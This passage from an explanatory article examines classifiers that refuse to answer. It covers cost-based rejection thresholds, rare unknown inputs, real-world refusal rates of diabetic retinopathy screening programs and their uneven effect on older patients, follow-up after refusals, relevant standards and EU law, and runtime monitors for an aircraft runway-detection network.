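*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so engineers can train a program to make it without estimating exact probabilities. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of a rejection may also vary from one input to the next. A hospital could set it higher at night, when no specialist is on duty.

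Errors often differ in severity too. Suppose that missing a disease carries a penalty of 10, a needless referral 1 and a refusal 0.5. If *q* is the probability of disease, the expected penalty is 10*q* for answering "no" and 1 − *q* for answering "yes". To minimize the expected penalty, the program should answer "no" when *q* is below 0.05, answer "yes" when *q* is above 0.5, and refuse in between.

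A threshold of 0.8, applied to the ten photographs in the first section, rejects the cat and dog on the sofa, the kind of ambiguous input it was made to reject. It also rejects the blurred dog, the bicycle and the car, but accepts the airplane, at 0.88, and the fox, at 0.96.

The rule fails on the airplane because *p* is calculated on the assumption that the picture shows a listed class. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, for the usual training penalty, the best decision depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. For an airplane, there is no true split of probability between "cat" and "dog" to compare them with.

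If engineers knew the probability *u* that an input belongs to an unknown class, they could repair the rule. Any label for an unknown input is wrong, so the expected cost of answering becomes

$$(1-u)(1-p) + u = 1 - p(1-u)$$

With *p* = 0.88 and *d* = 0.2, the program should reject the airplane whenever *u* is above about 0.09.

### When unknown inputs are rare

Engineers don't know *u*, so they use detection scores as a rough substitute. How useful these scores are depends on how many unknown inputs arrive. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector accepts 95% of the known inputs and 60% of the unknown ones. It rejects 495 of the 9,900 known inputs and 40 of the 100 unknown ones, so only 7.5% of its 535 rejections are unknown inputs. The other 60 unknown inputs still receive a label.

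The detector prevents 40 wrong labels but causes 535 rejections, so it is worthwhile only if labelling an unknown input is more than about 13 times (535 / 40) as harmful as a rejection. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unknown inputs.

| Unknown inputs per 10,000 | Total rejections | Unknown inputs rejected | Rejections per unknown input caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 504 | 4 | 126 |
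| 100 | 535 | 40 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 400 | 2 |

This slightly understates the detector's benefit because it assumes that the classifier would have labelled every rejected known input correctly. The classifier would have mislabelled some of those inputs, so rejecting them also prevents errors.

A better detector would help only to a limited extent. Even if it caught all 100 unknown inputs in the middle row, it would still reject 495 known ones, making about six rejections in total for each unknown input. When unknown inputs are rare, most of the harm from refusing comes from the 5% of known inputs that the usual threshold rejects.

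A looser threshold can therefore be the better choice. In the earlier ICONIC-444 results, for example, GRAM accepted 36% of near unknowns at the usual threshold and 55% at a looser one that accepted 99% of known images. If 1% of inputs were unknown, the usual threshold would catch 19 more unknowns per 10,000 inputs than the looser one, but would reject 415 more inputs in total. The stricter threshold is worth using only if labelling an unknown input does at least 22 times as much harm as a rejection.

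### Photographs that a screening program declined

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it may cause blindness if it isn't treated early. Two programs that look for it in photographs of the eye can refuse to classify a photograph when the image is unclear, so most refusals concern covariate shift. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, but the image is too unclear for the program to determine which.

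Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the program IDx-DR at ten primary care sites in the United States. Its maker funded the trial. Based on the results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR as the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that works without a clinician interpreting the image.

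One part of IDx-DR checks the photographs' focus, exposure, colour balance and whether they show the right area of the retina, and a separate part makes the diagnosis only if the images pass. In the study, staff had up to three attempts to get acceptable photographs. If all three failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

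Even then, the program gave no result for 33 of 852 participants (3.9%). Among the other 819, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to about 90% of the rest.

The figure of 87% leaves out the 33 refused patients, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33 to a specialist who finds those ten, the clinic and specialist together find 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88%. If the clinic sends the 33 home without further examination, it finds 173 of the 208, or 83%. With referral, however, the other 23 refused patients would see a specialist needlessly.

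The quality check does not test for diseases outside the program's task. Eleven of the 819 participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR returned "not detected" for six of them. That result was correct for diabetic retinopathy, but a patient who takes it to mean "healthy eyes" could be mistaken. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma.

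A German diabetes hospital had many more refusals with the same program. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients there between 2020 and 2021. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 26% of patients, and staff could not obtain a full set from a further 10.5%, so only 63% received a result.

The refusal rate depends on the clinic as well as the program. The two studies used different procedures. In the hospital, staff were not allowed to retake photographs that the program had declined, and they never used drops to widen the pupils because the drops can be risky for some patients. Practice also mattered. IDx-DR declined 47% of one medical student's photographs on the first day, none on the fourth, and 19% after a break of more than six months.

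Google's system in Thailand had similar difficulties. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for one to read their photographs. The system could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

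A Google medical AI declined more than a fifth of the images nurses gave it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Engineers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to decline poorer ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Staff told patients with declined images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the image, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

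Every retake also meant another upload, which took 60 to 90 seconds per image, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

The Thai figure counts images and the IDx-DR figures count patients, so the three are not directly comparable. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such deployments, gives a range of 3% to 24% for ungradable images. In another study it covers, the program rejected 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%, so more than half of the program's refusals might have been avoidable. The share was probably smaller for the German program, because ophthalmologists could grade only about a sixth of the images it declined (calculated from Hunfeld and colleagues' figures).

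### Refusals fall unevenly

An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a clinic's program refuses to classify 27 of 900 younger patients and 23 of 100 older ones. The overall refusal rate is 5%, which looks like the result of an ordinary threshold, but the rate is 3% for younger patients and 23% for older ones.

Something similar happened in the German hospital, where patients who received a result were 46 on average, while those whose photographs IDx-DR declined were 61. It declined 38% of patients in the oldest quarter, who were over 64. It also declined about 60% of patients with a documented cataract that obscured the retina, though there were only about 20 of them. Among the patients whose pupils the researchers measured, only 32% of those with pupils under 3 millimetres received a result.

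Some of the patients who got no result were among the most ill. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The program did not refuse these patients, but they left without a result, just as refused patients do. In the American trial, 30% of the refused patients had the disease, compared with 24% of the others, but with only 33 refusals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

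The trial does not show whether refusals differed by race. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people without a usable comparison and 28% of the 819 with one. But 40 of the 73 were missing the human experts' grade, which does not depend on IDx-DR, and the published table doesn't separate them from the 33 refusals. The review describes a different problem in Australia, which refusal rates alone would not have revealed. A program trained on images from a Chinese population raised more false alarms for Aboriginal patients than for others.

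Engineers could set a separate threshold for each group so that the refusal rates match. The program would then accept worse photographs from older patients and might miss more disease. Widening the pupils addresses one cause of the difference instead of hiding it. Whether that is practical depends on the staff, the time available and the risk to the patient.

### What happens after a refusal

The value of *d* in Chow's rule depends on what follows a refusal. In the Thai clinics, a refusal at first led to an automatic referral, which could make a patient miss a day's work. Emma Beede, who led the research, describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) how eye specialists began to review the declined images together with the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if necessary. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, which lowered *d* without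 any change to the classifier.

Human review is a good response to a refusal when reviewers have time and can see something that the program cannot, but it uses the specialist time that the program was supposed to save. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, specialists checked every image as a safety measure. This protects patients from confident errors as well as refusals, but it saves little expert labour.

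Retaking the measurement often costs less. IDx-DR reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so staff know what to correct. A new photograph helps if the camera was badly aimed, but not if a cataract is blurring the image.

A second sensor can supply information that the first one lacks. For a program that finds the runway in a photograph taken during landing, satellite navigation can show whether the aircraft is in the expected position. It cannot reveal fog in the photograph, because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position. A second sensor is most useful when it still works in the conditions that make the first one fail.

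A machine that cannot wait for a person needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping may do little harm when a slow vehicle is on an empty road, but as the robotaxi cases showed, a stopped car can block an ambulance. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, although the crew can abandon the landing if they learn of the problem early enough. In such cases, engineers have to include the danger of the fallback in *d*.

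Engineers can also keep rejected inputs, have people label them and retrain the classifier, as in open-world recognition. This does not help the person waiting for an answer now. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the labellers would have to look at about 13 rejected inputs to find each unknown one. They would never see the 60 unknown inputs that the classifier accepted. Those probably resemble the known classes most closely, so retraining on rejections alone would leave out the examples the classifier most needs.

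### What standards and law ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because its software cannot cope with a situation. The Tempe crash involved such a hazard. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones, by testing and by monitoring vehicles in use. An "unknown" output may help with this, but the standard does not require one.

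European aviation guidance addresses rejection more directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a learned component is supposed to work, such as particular places or times of day. According to Dario and colleagues, the agency recommends training data that represents this domain and stresses monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs. The EASA paper is guidance for companies seeking approval, not a law.

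Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

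A classifier that refers doubtful inputs to a person could help a company meet both articles. Neither article requires an "unknown" output or sets a refusal rate, so a company could also rely on other safeguards. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

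### When a closed world is reasonable

A classifier may not need to reject unknown inputs if somebody controls what reaches it. On a factory line that carries two kinds of part, perhaps one object in a thousand is something else. By the earlier calculation, a typical detector would reject 126 objects for each unknown one it caught. Unless a foreign object could injure someone or destroy a machine, the factory would do better to label everything and find the few mistakes in a later inspection.

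People can also use rules to keep out unsuitable inputs. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff can check these criteria before taking a photograph, so the program doesn't have to recognise patients outside the group. But the rule works only where people apply it. The German hospital study excluded nobody who agreed to take part, and its youngest patient was eight.

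Dario and colleagues tested how much such limits help, using the program that finds a runway in a photograph. Their operational design domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a certain range of positions and angles. They compared three monitors, each of which could refuse an image:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, using data that other sensors would supply. It did not check the weather or the light.
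- The distribution monitor measured four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, and refused images with values rare in training.
- The model monitor compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

They used 2,212 artificial images and counted the program as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The table is calculated from their results.

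| Monitor | Images refused | Refused images that the program had got wrong | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 20% |
| Domain | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Distribution | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Model | 11% | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 41% | 24% | 18% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also needlessly refused 31% of all images, and the error rate on the images they accepted hardly fell. The domain and distribution monitors did little better than refusing images at random, because the program made errors about as often on ordinary images as on unusual ones. Limiting a system to familiar conditions prevents only errors that unfamiliar conditions cause. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors refuse too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They used deliberately simple monitors and a small network, so more sophisticated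 ones may well perform better.

Dario and colleagues then altered the images to imitate fog, blur, glare and sensor noise. With slight noise, the program still classified 68% of the images correctly, but the distribution monitor refused practically all the images. With moderate blur, the program was right on 58%, and the monitor refused every image. They consider refusing these images acceptable because such conditions are rare.

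For a landing aircraft, refusing is probably right, since an error rate of 32% is far too high. But these images all show a runway, and a network trained on noisy and blurred examples might handle many more of them. The monitor could then refuse fewer images without letting more errors through, which adjusting the threshold cannot achieve. Beede makes the same argument about the dark and blurred photographs from Thailand. An experienced clinician can often allow for poor lighting when reading an image, and she thinks engineers should train AI systems to do so too.
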